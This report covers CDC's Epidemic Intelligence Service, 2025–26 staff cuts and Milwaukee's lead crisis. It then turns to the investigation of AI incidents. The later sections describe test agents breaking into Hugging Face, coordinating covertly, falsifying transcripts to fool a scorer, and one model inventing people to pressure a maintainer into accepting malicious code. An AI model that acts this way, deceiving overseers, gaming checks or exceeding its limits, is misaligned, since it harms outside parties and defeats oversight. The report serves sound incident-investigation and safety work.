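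The Thai data give this reply some support. Staff recorded 1,140 factors that had helped them meet the target. Of these, 449 concerned coordination, including 243 for good coordination between public health units, and only 14 concerned health professionals' training in surveillance and response. Graduates in Papua New Guinea said that their networks helped them apply their skills, while jealous colleagues and managers who overlooked them got in the way. *The United Kingdom Field Epidemiology Training Programme* (Dey, Brown and colleagues, 2019) lists a national network with common standards as one of the program's three official objectives.

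But people readily credit cooperation when they describe their own successes. Coordination problems were also the second largest group of obstacles in Thailand, with 186 entries, more than four decades after its FETP began. Sometimes a clear rule is enough to fix such a problem. In a camp in northern Thailand, a diarrhea outbreak went undetected for too long because aid workers were reporting to local health staff through the wrong channels. Officials fixed this with a data-sharing protocol, which did not require anyone to have investigated an outbreak together.

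The reply also works less well for the EIS than for an FETP. EIS officers leave after two years, so permanent staff and graduates who stay in public health have most of the lasting relationships. If a shared course and an annual conference create enough trust, a government could have the network without paying for investigations all year. The reply is plausible for the first days of a response, when people need to know whom to call, but it supports the yearly caseload less than its defenders suppose.

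### A study that could settle the matter

A ministry that cannot train everyone at once could draw lots to decide which districts receive training first, and researchers could compare them with the districts still waiting. No district would lose anything, since most would have to wait anyway. Ethiopia had such a backlog in 2019, when about a quarter of its more than 1,000 district surveillance officers had taken the Frontline course.

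That would measure the effect of the course. To measure the effect of practice, the ministry would also randomly assign half the graduates to join outbreak investigations in other districts several times a year, while the rest kept to their usual reporting duties. If routine investigations prepare officers for emergencies, the first group should respond better to the next one.

Researchers could compare responses using the 7-1-7 intervals, with the dates checked by people who did not know which group each district was in. If the share of events meeting the target rose from 50 to 60 percent, a study would need about 390 events in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. It would need more than that in practice because events in the same district tend to resemble one another. Thailand recorded 827 events with complete dates in 18 months, so a country of that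 size could collect enough in two or three years.

Studying only real events would give a biased answer, because officers with more practice may notice small outbreaks that others miss, and the two groups would then be responding to different kinds of events. Researchers should therefore also send every district the same fictitious reports and time the responses. To test the skills that small outbreaks don't exercise, they could run unannounced drills in which an officer has to supervise fifty contact tracers, share out scarce vaccine and brief a governor who disagrees.

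A cheaper study could compare the later emergency work of people who narrowly got into the EIS with that of people who narrowly missed a place. This would largely remove selection bias, but each class has few such people, and many of those turned away would find similar jobs elsewhere.

A drill can't reproduce months of exhaustion or real political pressure. The randomized study would be most informative if it ran for many years, because the groups would already be in place if a large epidemic struck.

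## Budget cuts and political control of the corps

The founders of the EIS expected visible, useful work in quiet years to protect the corps's budget. CDC has lost about 30 percent of its staff since February 2025, and the EIS survived every round of cuts. But many of the specialists its officers depend on lost their jobs, and there is little evidence that the corps survived because of its everyday usefulness.

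### Threats to the EIS in 2025

In mid-February 2025, CDC's leaders warned first-year EIS officers, and some of the health departments they worked with, that the officers would lose their jobs. New officers count as probationary staff, who lack the usual civil service protection against dismissal. Environmental Health News' *Trump administration cuts thousands of HHS jobs, including CDC disease investigators* summarized an early Associated Press report that the layoffs included 50 of the officers. That report soon proved wrong, as the officers were not among those who received termination letters late on 15 February, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*.

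CDC planned to dismiss about 1,270 other probationary workers. Some were trainees who, like many EIS officers, did routine local work. KFF Health News' *CDC Firings Undermine Public Health Work Far Beyond Washington* describes one trainee, Cruanes, who contacted newly arrived immigrants and refugees at risk of tuberculosis so that city clinics could screen them. About two weeks later, CDC invited some 180 people back, according to *‘Read this email immediately’* (Stobbe, 2025).

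On 1 April the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, began dismissing about 2,400 more CDC employees, including some whole units. The dismissals did not include the EIS, but a federal hiring freeze threatened its next class. The incoming officers matched with host offices that spring before HHS had approved their hiring, and without approval the corps would have shrunk by about half. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reports that HHS granted an exemption and that a mix-up inside CDC had caused part of the delay in approval.

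The next threat came on 10 October, during a shutdown of the federal government, when more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Over Half of 1,300 CDC Employees Laid Off Were Rehired Immediately* (2025) reports that 70 of them were EIS officers, about three quarters of the corps. Debra Houry, CDC's former chief medical officer, told Newsday that two officers were on their way to an Ebola outbreak in the DRC. The day after the notices went out, a federal health official promised to reverse the officers' layoffs.

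| 2025 | Threat | Result for the EIS | Result for other CDC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Dismissal of probationary staff | CDC warned first-year officers, then spared them | About 1,270 due to go; about 180 invited back |
| April | Mass layoffs | No reported dismissals | About 2,400 notices; HHS withdrew more than 450 in June |
| Spring | Hiring freeze | HHS exempted the new class | Most hiring stopped |
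| October | Layoffs during the shutdown | About 70 notices, soon reversed | More than 1,300 notices in all; about 700 withdrawn |

The October totals come from the employees' union, as quoted in *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs* (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025). The "hundreds" in that headline is an exaggeration, since the whole corps had fewer than 100 officers. A federal judge later halted the remaining layoffs, according to Michigan Public's *With new cuts at CDC* (2025).

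### Milwaukee asks for help with lead

Because a specialist has to supervise each Epi-Aid, CDC may have to refuse a request even when EIS officers are free. This happened to Milwaukee in the spring of 2025.

In January a test had found a high level of lead, which damages the brain, in a local child's blood. Goodman's *A city responding to a lead crisis in schools* describes how health staff searched the family's home and close relatives' homes and found no lead. The child's level did not fall as it should have, so they checked the child's school and found lead dust and old lead paint. By 26 March the health department had confirmed hazards in four school buildings and seen significant ones in seven of ten others. All but 11 of the district's 144 campuses were built before 1978, when the United States banned lead-based house paint.

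That day the city's health commissioner and a state medical officer asked CDC for an Epi-Aid. Their letter listed six tasks, including a plan for mass blood testing, a database of the results and an analysis of lead levels among students (Totoraitis and Bedno, 2025). The city would direct the work and own the data. The city wanted three or four people, according to WUWM (2025).

On 1 April HHS eliminated CDC's lead branch. Two days later CDC declined Milwaukee's request "due to the complete loss of our Lead Program", in a letter that Tirrell and Goodman quote in *CDC denies Milwaukee’s request for help with unsafe lead levels*. The EIS still had its officers, but a CDC employee told Goodman that an officer sent to Milwaukee would have worked with CDC's lead experts, and CDC no longer had any.

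Congress had kept the lead program's funding at $51 million for fiscal year 2025, as the Office of Rep. Gwen Moore (2025) pointed out in a letter to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In May, Kennedy told senators, "We have a team in Milwaukee." Milwaukee's health commissioner, Michael Totoraitis, said there was no such team. One federal employee had come briefly to help validate a machine, which was unrelated to the Epi-Aid request (Michigan Public, *'Which is it?' RFK Jr. waffles on cuts to lead poisoning prevention*, 2025).

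HHS reinstated the entire lead team on 11 June, ten weeks after dismissing it, according to CNN (2025). CDC later gave the city nearly $400,000 to screen up to 8,000 students. By the time the head of the lead branch visited the screening in February 2026, the city and the school district had done most of the emergency work themselves. Nine or ten inspectors had spent their Saturdays checking schools thoroughly, and the district had stabilized the paint in 99 of them.

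The City of Milwaukee Health Department's *One Year Later* reports that the response found seven children with elevated lead levels and definitively linked only one of them to a school. The others also had lead risks at home. These findings do not show whether CDC's refusal harmed anyone, because a city that tests fewer children finds fewer cases, and mass testing was the first task on the list. The later screening may not show this either, since the amount of lead in a child's blood falls once the exposure stops.

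### CDC's losses by the autumn of 2026

Many other specialists did not return. The analysis behind the 30 percent figure, which CDC's union supported, estimates that the agency had 12,705 civil servants in March 2025. CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* reports that by May 2026, 3,539 had left and another 271 were on paid leave, barred from working. Without the people on leave, the loss is 28 percent. The government's own personnel figures, cited by Michigan State University (2026), show a similar drop of 27 percent, from 12,934 in January 2025 to 9,453 in March 2026.

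The division of parasitic diseases and malaria was one of the units that disappeared. Half of CDC's money for malaria control had come through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration closed in 2025. Christopher Braden, who heads the center that housed the division, called dismantling it one of his most painful decisions as a manager. He told a conference in November 2026 that CDC had moved some of the division's work elsewhere and kept a core group on malaria, but had lost many of the experts it had relied on (reported in Davis, 2026, *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities*).

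Officers also need support staff. Houry said the October notices went to the office that checks the fit of protective masks before CDC sends people into the field. An employee said they also went to nearly 90 percent of the human resources office.

The kinds of posts open to new officers have changed too. In CDC's list of host offices for every officer serving in July 2025, the centers for chronic disease, for injury, for global health, and for HIV, hepatitis and tuberculosis together hosted 14 officers from the class of 2024 but four from the class of 2025. The two centers that handle most other infections hosted 16 from each class. The class of 2025 chose its posts weeks after the April layoffs, so the layoffs probably explain part of this shift. Neither class had anyone at the environmental health center, home of the lead branch.

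CDC has been slow to replace the people it lost. From January to July 2026 it hired 95 people, about one for every six who had been laid off or put on leave, according to a union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). By the same measure, the FDA had replaced 39 percent and the agency that runs Medicare had hired more people than it lost. This measure leaves out people who resigned or retired. When they are included, CDC lost 3,810 working employees and hired about one for every 40. In October 2026 CDC's leaders told staff that a hiring plan was nearly finished, but employees had heard similar messages since March, according to Heckman's *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (2026).

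### The appeal for Ebola screeners

In May 2026, as the Ebola outbreak in the DRC grew, CDC asked its staff to volunteer for urgent work at American ports of entry. The acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in an email seen by Reuters that the agency was recruiting beyond its usual pool of emergency responders. Volunteers, who needed their supervisor's approval, might watch arriving travelers for signs of illness, take temperatures and refer suspected cases for further assessment.

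The appeal is weak evidence that the cuts had left CDC unprepared. Large responses, including the one to COVID-19, drew on people outside the corps long before the cuts, and taking temperatures at an airport doesn't require a field epidemiologist.

The same task does take up a larger share of a smaller agency's staff. At the end of May, CDC had 54 people at airports and health stations. If each deployment lasted 29 days, the average in 2022, filling those posts for a year would take about 680 deployments. If a different person went each time, they would make up 5 percent of the staff CDC had in March 2025 and nearly 8 percent of those still working there in May 2026.

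### Offices abroad and the money for FETPs

CDC closed its offices in Angola and South Sudan around the beginning of October 2026. The Zimbabwe office is due to close at the end of the year, and about a dozen more in the coming years, according to CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors*, which relays a report by *Politico*. An unnamed CDC official blamed reduced funding, State Department limits on operations, and security problems.

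The closures are part of the administration's "America First Global Health Strategy". Under it, countries receive CDC's help only if they agree to pay more of their own health costs over time and to show better results. By October, 35 countries had agreed; Zimbabwe refused. Signing an agreement did not keep a CDC office open in Angola, which will receive $71 million over three years, or in South Sudan, which will receive $146 million.

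Critics fear that the United States will hear about outbreaks later. Asia Russell, who directs the HIV organization Health GAP, asked who would "pick up the phone" in Zimbabwe if Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, appeared there. The critics' fear is a prediction, but permanent offices do matter in an emergency. In June 2026, CDC had far more permanent staff in the DRC and Uganda than people it had sent overseas for Ebola.

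Field epidemiology training programs (FETPs) may lose their resident advisers as well as American money. The sums for Angola and South Sudan cover health aid in general, and CIDRAP gives no separate figure for field epidemiology. A few governments, such as Jordan's, already paid for their own programs, and Guinea's government has taken over running its program. In other countries, most replacements for the American money are still proposals, such as tuition fees and paid investigations.

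If districts had to pay for investigations, they might report fewer outbreaks, and trainees would then get less practice. Tuition fees avoid that problem, but they favor people who can afford them over the district staff whom Frontline courses were meant to reach. A government budget line would be safer, but the new agreements also ask ministries to pay more for the rest of their health systems, and a ministry can postpone a training course more easily than it can stop buying medicines.

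### The administration's reasons and the replies

HHS gave different reasons for the cuts at different times. In February 2025 its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said it was supporting the president's efforts to "restructure and streamline the federal government". In April he said CDC was returning to its "core mission" of preparing for and responding to epidemics, and that lead work would continue in another office. Kennedy has said that CDC suffered from "mission creep". In October Nixon said that HHS was reversing the agency's pandemic-era growth, and that HHS's own divisions had designated the affected employees as non-essential. The Associated Press reported that the October layoffs were also meant to pressure Democrats in Congress to end the shutdown.

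CDC has limited staff and has to choose its work, and some of what EIS officers have done, such as surveying sidewalks and tobacco sales, is poor practice for an epidemic. But if CDC kept to a core mission of infections, officers would lose about a fifth of their Epi-Aids, based on the 2005–2014 caseload. Investigators also often don't know at first whether a problem is infectious, as with the brain illness that killed Indian children, which turned out to come from fruit.

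The cuts also did not follow this argument closely. The October notices went to leaders of CDC's measles response and people working on Ebola. The new agency meant to take over chronic disease and environmental health still did not exist in August 2026, according to ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026).

HHS blamed the withdrawn October notices on a coding error. In a court declaration, its head of personnel said the department had sent 1,760 notices instead of the intended 982, or 778 too many (FedScoop, *CDC sent RIF notices, then pulled some back*). If the union is right that CDC withdrew about 700, most of the mistaken notices went to CDC. These numbers make an error believable, but they also support the critics' complaint that HHS didn't know whom it was dismissing. William Resh, a professor of public management, told FedScoop that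 the administration could hardly call workers redundant without a clear account of who did what.

Kennedy had expected mistakes. According to Moore's letter, he said HHS would make "80 percent cuts" and then have to bring back 20 percent. This approach works only if the department can reverse a mistake before it does damage. CDC refused Milwaukee's request two days after the layoffs, and the specialists did not come back until more than two months later.

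The people who run CDC's programs also have less say in decisions about its staff. In February 2025 managers ranked their probationary employees, but officials told CBS News that political appointees outside the agency made the final choices. The number of career senior executives at CDC fell by 42.9 percent between December 2024 and February 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. From January 2025 to early August 2026, CDC spent less than a month under a director whom the Senate had confirmed.

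Outside control has also extended to publications. In January 2025 the administration ordered federal health agencies to pause external communications. CDC's weekly bulletin, which had published many of its COVID-19 investigations, missed an issue for the first time since 1952.

### How much harm has the evidence shown?

The best-documented effects are losses of capacity, such as Milwaukee's refused request, the dismantled malaria division and the closed offices. It is much harder to show that people became ill as a result. The Partnership for Public Service says changes at federal agencies affected the response to measles, Ebola and cyclosporiasis, but staffing figures cannot show by how much.

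In November 2026 the United States lost its measles elimination status (Heckman (2026), *CDC looks to bolster employee morale after U.S. loses measles elimination status*). A country loses this status when measles spreads continuously for a year or more. The cuts may have contributed, but measles spread in communities with low vaccination rates, and CDC still sent teams to the Texas outbreak. The smaller corps is also not clear evidence of the cuts' effects, because the yearly class had already shrunk sharply in 2024, before the cuts began.

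In June 2025 CDC told a court that the states were not suffering "irreparable harm", while its own leaders lamented a "loss of expertise and capacity", according to Government Executive's *CDC has shed one-quarter of staff* (2025). Both statements could be true, because irreparable harm is a demanding legal standard. Some effects may never be measurable, since a CDC scientist quoted by Michigan State University said that the administration had "compromised our ability to collect the data" that would show them.

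### What protected the corps

The EIS had influential defenders. Anne Schuchat, an EIS graduate and former second-in-command at CDC, warned in February 2025 that cutting the program would make the country "less safe", and spoke to reporters again in October. Many state epidemiologists are also EIS graduates. State and local health departments would have lost staff working in their offices. The nickname "disease detectives" also makes it easy for reporters to explain what the officers do.

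The timing fits the idea that these advantages saved the corps, but HHS has not said publicly why it spared the officers in February. When it exempted the new class from the hiring freeze, it said that officers "investigate outbreaks, analyze public health data, respond to emergencies, and support health departments". This is the closest thing to official support for the founders' claim, but a spokesperson's description of a program may not be the reason for keeping it. The program also fitted the administration's stated priority of responding to outbreaks. If the October notices were a coding error, HHS would probably have reversed them even without a campaign.

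Other CDC programs were cut despite their everyday usefulness, which gives more reason to doubt that such usefulness protects a program. The tuberculosis trainee did useful local work and lost his job, although he may have been among those CDC called back. HHS eliminated the lead branch while it was helping a city in a crisis, and congressional hearings and national press coverage may have helped bring the branch back. The smoking office ran a campaign that researchers credit with saving billions of dollars in health care costs, yet its staff were still on leave in October 2026. Fame, influential graduates and a close fit with the government's priorities may matter more than usefulness, but the EIS had all three, so its survival cannot show which of them mattered.

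In 2025 the immediate threat came from the executive branch, which could dismiss staff while the budget remained. CDC's early leaders had worried about budget cutters in Congress, but Congress has kept funding the programs. For 2026, it gave the smoking office $246 million and the Alzheimer's program $41 million. The union counts about 50 such "zombie" programs, which have money but few or no staff.

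Congress responded in January 2026 with a law that requires HHS to keep enough staff to carry out its statutory duties, but the law sets no minimum for any program. A minimum number of EIS officers would protect the corps more directly, but it would not have helped Milwaukee unless the law had also protected the lead-poisoning specialists.

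## Who investigates serious AI incidents now

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or use causes harm or nearly does. In 2026 the company that built the system usually investigates the serious ones, sometimes with a few outside researchers working on terms the company sets. The best-documented cases of the year involved AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In each case, agents taking a test of hacking skill went on to target real people or organizations.

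### How investigators work

Responders first stop the agents and secure the evidence. They need the transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran, the results and, usually, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked (its chain of thought). They also need the exact version of the model, because developers retrain models often and a newer version may behave differently. An agent with enough access can alter the records of what it did, so investigators have to check the transcripts against other logs as they rebuild the timeline.

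They also search for further cases, as officers do in an outbreak, and can likewise miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, its staff came across a set the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some, and found no other case as serious.

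Next, an AI investigator can put the same model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it acts differently. Outbreak investigations have no real equivalent to this step; Rubin could not hold the Oswego supper again without the vanilla ice cream. Repeating the test many times checks an explanation more directly than comparing people who happened to eat different foods. The investigator needs access to the model, which the developer controls.

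Finally, investigators recommend changes to the model's training, to the limits on what it can reach, or to the monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in what it thought was an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

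OpenAI published a technical report in August. Its chronology shows that staff noticed parts of the problem three times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in a shared software store during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
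| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Found that agents had taken administrator control, and began rebuilding the store |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not detected the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

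Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both.

OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. As in King County in 2020, some people had seen early signs, but the information did not lead to action in time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

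The company's staff should now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A new protocol will define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of the attack. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. It sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models that would otherwise have cost about $400,000.

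The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their message board. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

METR had planned only one visit, but the later ones made a large difference. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This resembles building the suspected cause into a case definition, because agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack would mostly be missing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team learned only on that visit that a word it had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

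About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Their chains of thought show that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group find ways to cheat on the test. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved.

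At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. All the falsifications the team found were small trials, and the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. METR can't rule out subtler changes, since a successful one would be hard to see.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had decided that their tasks were impossible and that they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. If METR is right, better protection of the answers would not have removed the main motive.

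OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there (93/7 divided by 198/700). But unsolved tasks are also the hardest, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked. To separate these explanations, investigators could give agents both impossible tasks and very hard but solvable ones, with the same time limit. METR's team could not do that with the main model, which OpenAI had locked away and said its own researchers could not use either.

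### What the terms left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The agreement excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The account of missed warnings in the table above therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

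To explain the agents' behavior, OpenAI reviewed past training runs and concluded that they had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, for probing systems outside their task and for improvising ways to communicate. This explanation is plausible, and more believable because it reflects badly on the company, but METR's team had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions that METR points out. One of these concerns how the main model was trained and used. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one.

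METR's staff also knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. EIS officers depend on invitations too, and the host usually keeps control of the data, but a state health department has seldom caused the outbreak it asks CDC to investigate.

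Another criticism is that the team gave most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. Sol left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to accept the agents' own view of what they had done. METR did not catch Sol lying but says it might have missed a lie. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

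Three people could not have covered this material in six days without AI. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, so its broad account of who used the board is probably right. Its accounts of individual episodes are less reliable because Sol chose and summarized many of them.

METR had asked for wider access than it received. In late July it called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, root-cause investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that a full investigation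 could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones, like the work at OpenAI, so that the public gets basic facts sooner.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### The UK AI Security Institute investigates its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several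 people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and these rates are only a rough guide to how the models differ.

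AISI had helped to cause the incident, so, like OpenAI, it was investigating itself. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agents to have no permitted solution. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. But AISI had not built the model, and Anthropic analyzed the incident separately and published on the same day. AISI has a motive to stress the model's faults, and Anthropic the test's, so a finding they share deserves more trust than a finding from either one alone.

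UK AISI announced the results of the inquiry on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 had written during the test that the maintainer was a fictional character, which suggested the innocent explanation that it attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning the incident in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

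On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

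As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the attack would harm someone real and was outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its conduct. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. AISI had given the agents no such instruction in the original test, and a clear prohibition would probably have prevented most of the attacks. Even so, 3 failures in 25 trials is far too many for a safeguard.

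Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning was motivated in part, in that it accepted poor evidence when doing so let it continue the task. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared, and every such argument they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional. They report that Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated its own incidents.

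To see whether the problem was more widespread, they ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or less.

These figures may not predict what the models would do in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of its trials that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Several newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, often suspected that the researchers were testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test. They think training that favors finishing the task is a likely cause of the attacks, but they had no access to information about the training.

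| Access METR calls for | METR at OpenAI | AISI's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Not the main one | Yes |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board | Yes, from its own test |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers | Its own staff had run the test |
| Search of the training data | Outside the agreed scope | No |
| Retraining without part of the data | Outside the agreed scope | No |

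AISI could test explanations of the model's behavior, but METR's team could barely do this for the main model at OpenAI. Neither group could trace the behavior to its origin in training. AISI is now sharing its transcripts with METR for a third review.

### How many incidents there are to investigate

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR (2026) rates each incident on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and what it did to avoid detection. Ratings like these could help investigators decide which incidents deserve a full investigation.

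OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few of these can be among METR's 44, so the two lists together contain about 60 incidents, compared with an average of 81 Epi-Aids a year in 2005–2014. But the AI incidents come from a few companies that chose to share information, and many were probably too minor to need an outside team.

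Public databases are much larger and cover many other kinds of harm, such as fraud and car crashes. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* lists all 19 actions in AISI's test as a single incident, number 1633. Counted the same way, the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would also be a single incident.

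Legally required reports could eventually give a better count of incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

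These laws may produce few reports about cases like those of July 2026. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The European Commission had nonetheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

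### Why incident counts do not measure risk

Even a complete list of reports would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the number of reports depends on three things: how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm anyone reports. In simplified form:

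reports = uses × harmful events per use × share reported

If use doubles and press attention raises the share of incidents reported by half, the number of reports triples even though each use is as safe as before. Langmuir's instruction to count cases and measure the population addresses the growth in use, but not the change in reporting. AI databases record cases but usually lack data on how much the systems are used.

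Abraham and colleagues also borrow from public health the practice of classifying a problem by phase when the data are too poor for exact rates. Their six phases are, in order, no evidenced occurrence (meaning only that nobody has recorded a case), rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a persistent problem without effective controls, a persistent problem with effective controls, and a rare, controlled problem.

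The researchers tried the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had only 75 self-driving car incidents over 128 months, with none in 57 percent of the months, and reports came an average of 170 days late. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the phase from such data, and that a panel of experts should decide with the models' help. Faked videos and voices have no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers used the popularity of free deepfake software instead, which is a poor measure of how often people use it to commit fraud.

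*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies the same three factors but reaches a more optimistic conclusion about public data. It finds that the data can support a meaningful analysis of a narrow question, such as whether self-harm involving chatbots is growing, if analysts estimate trends in use and in harm separately.

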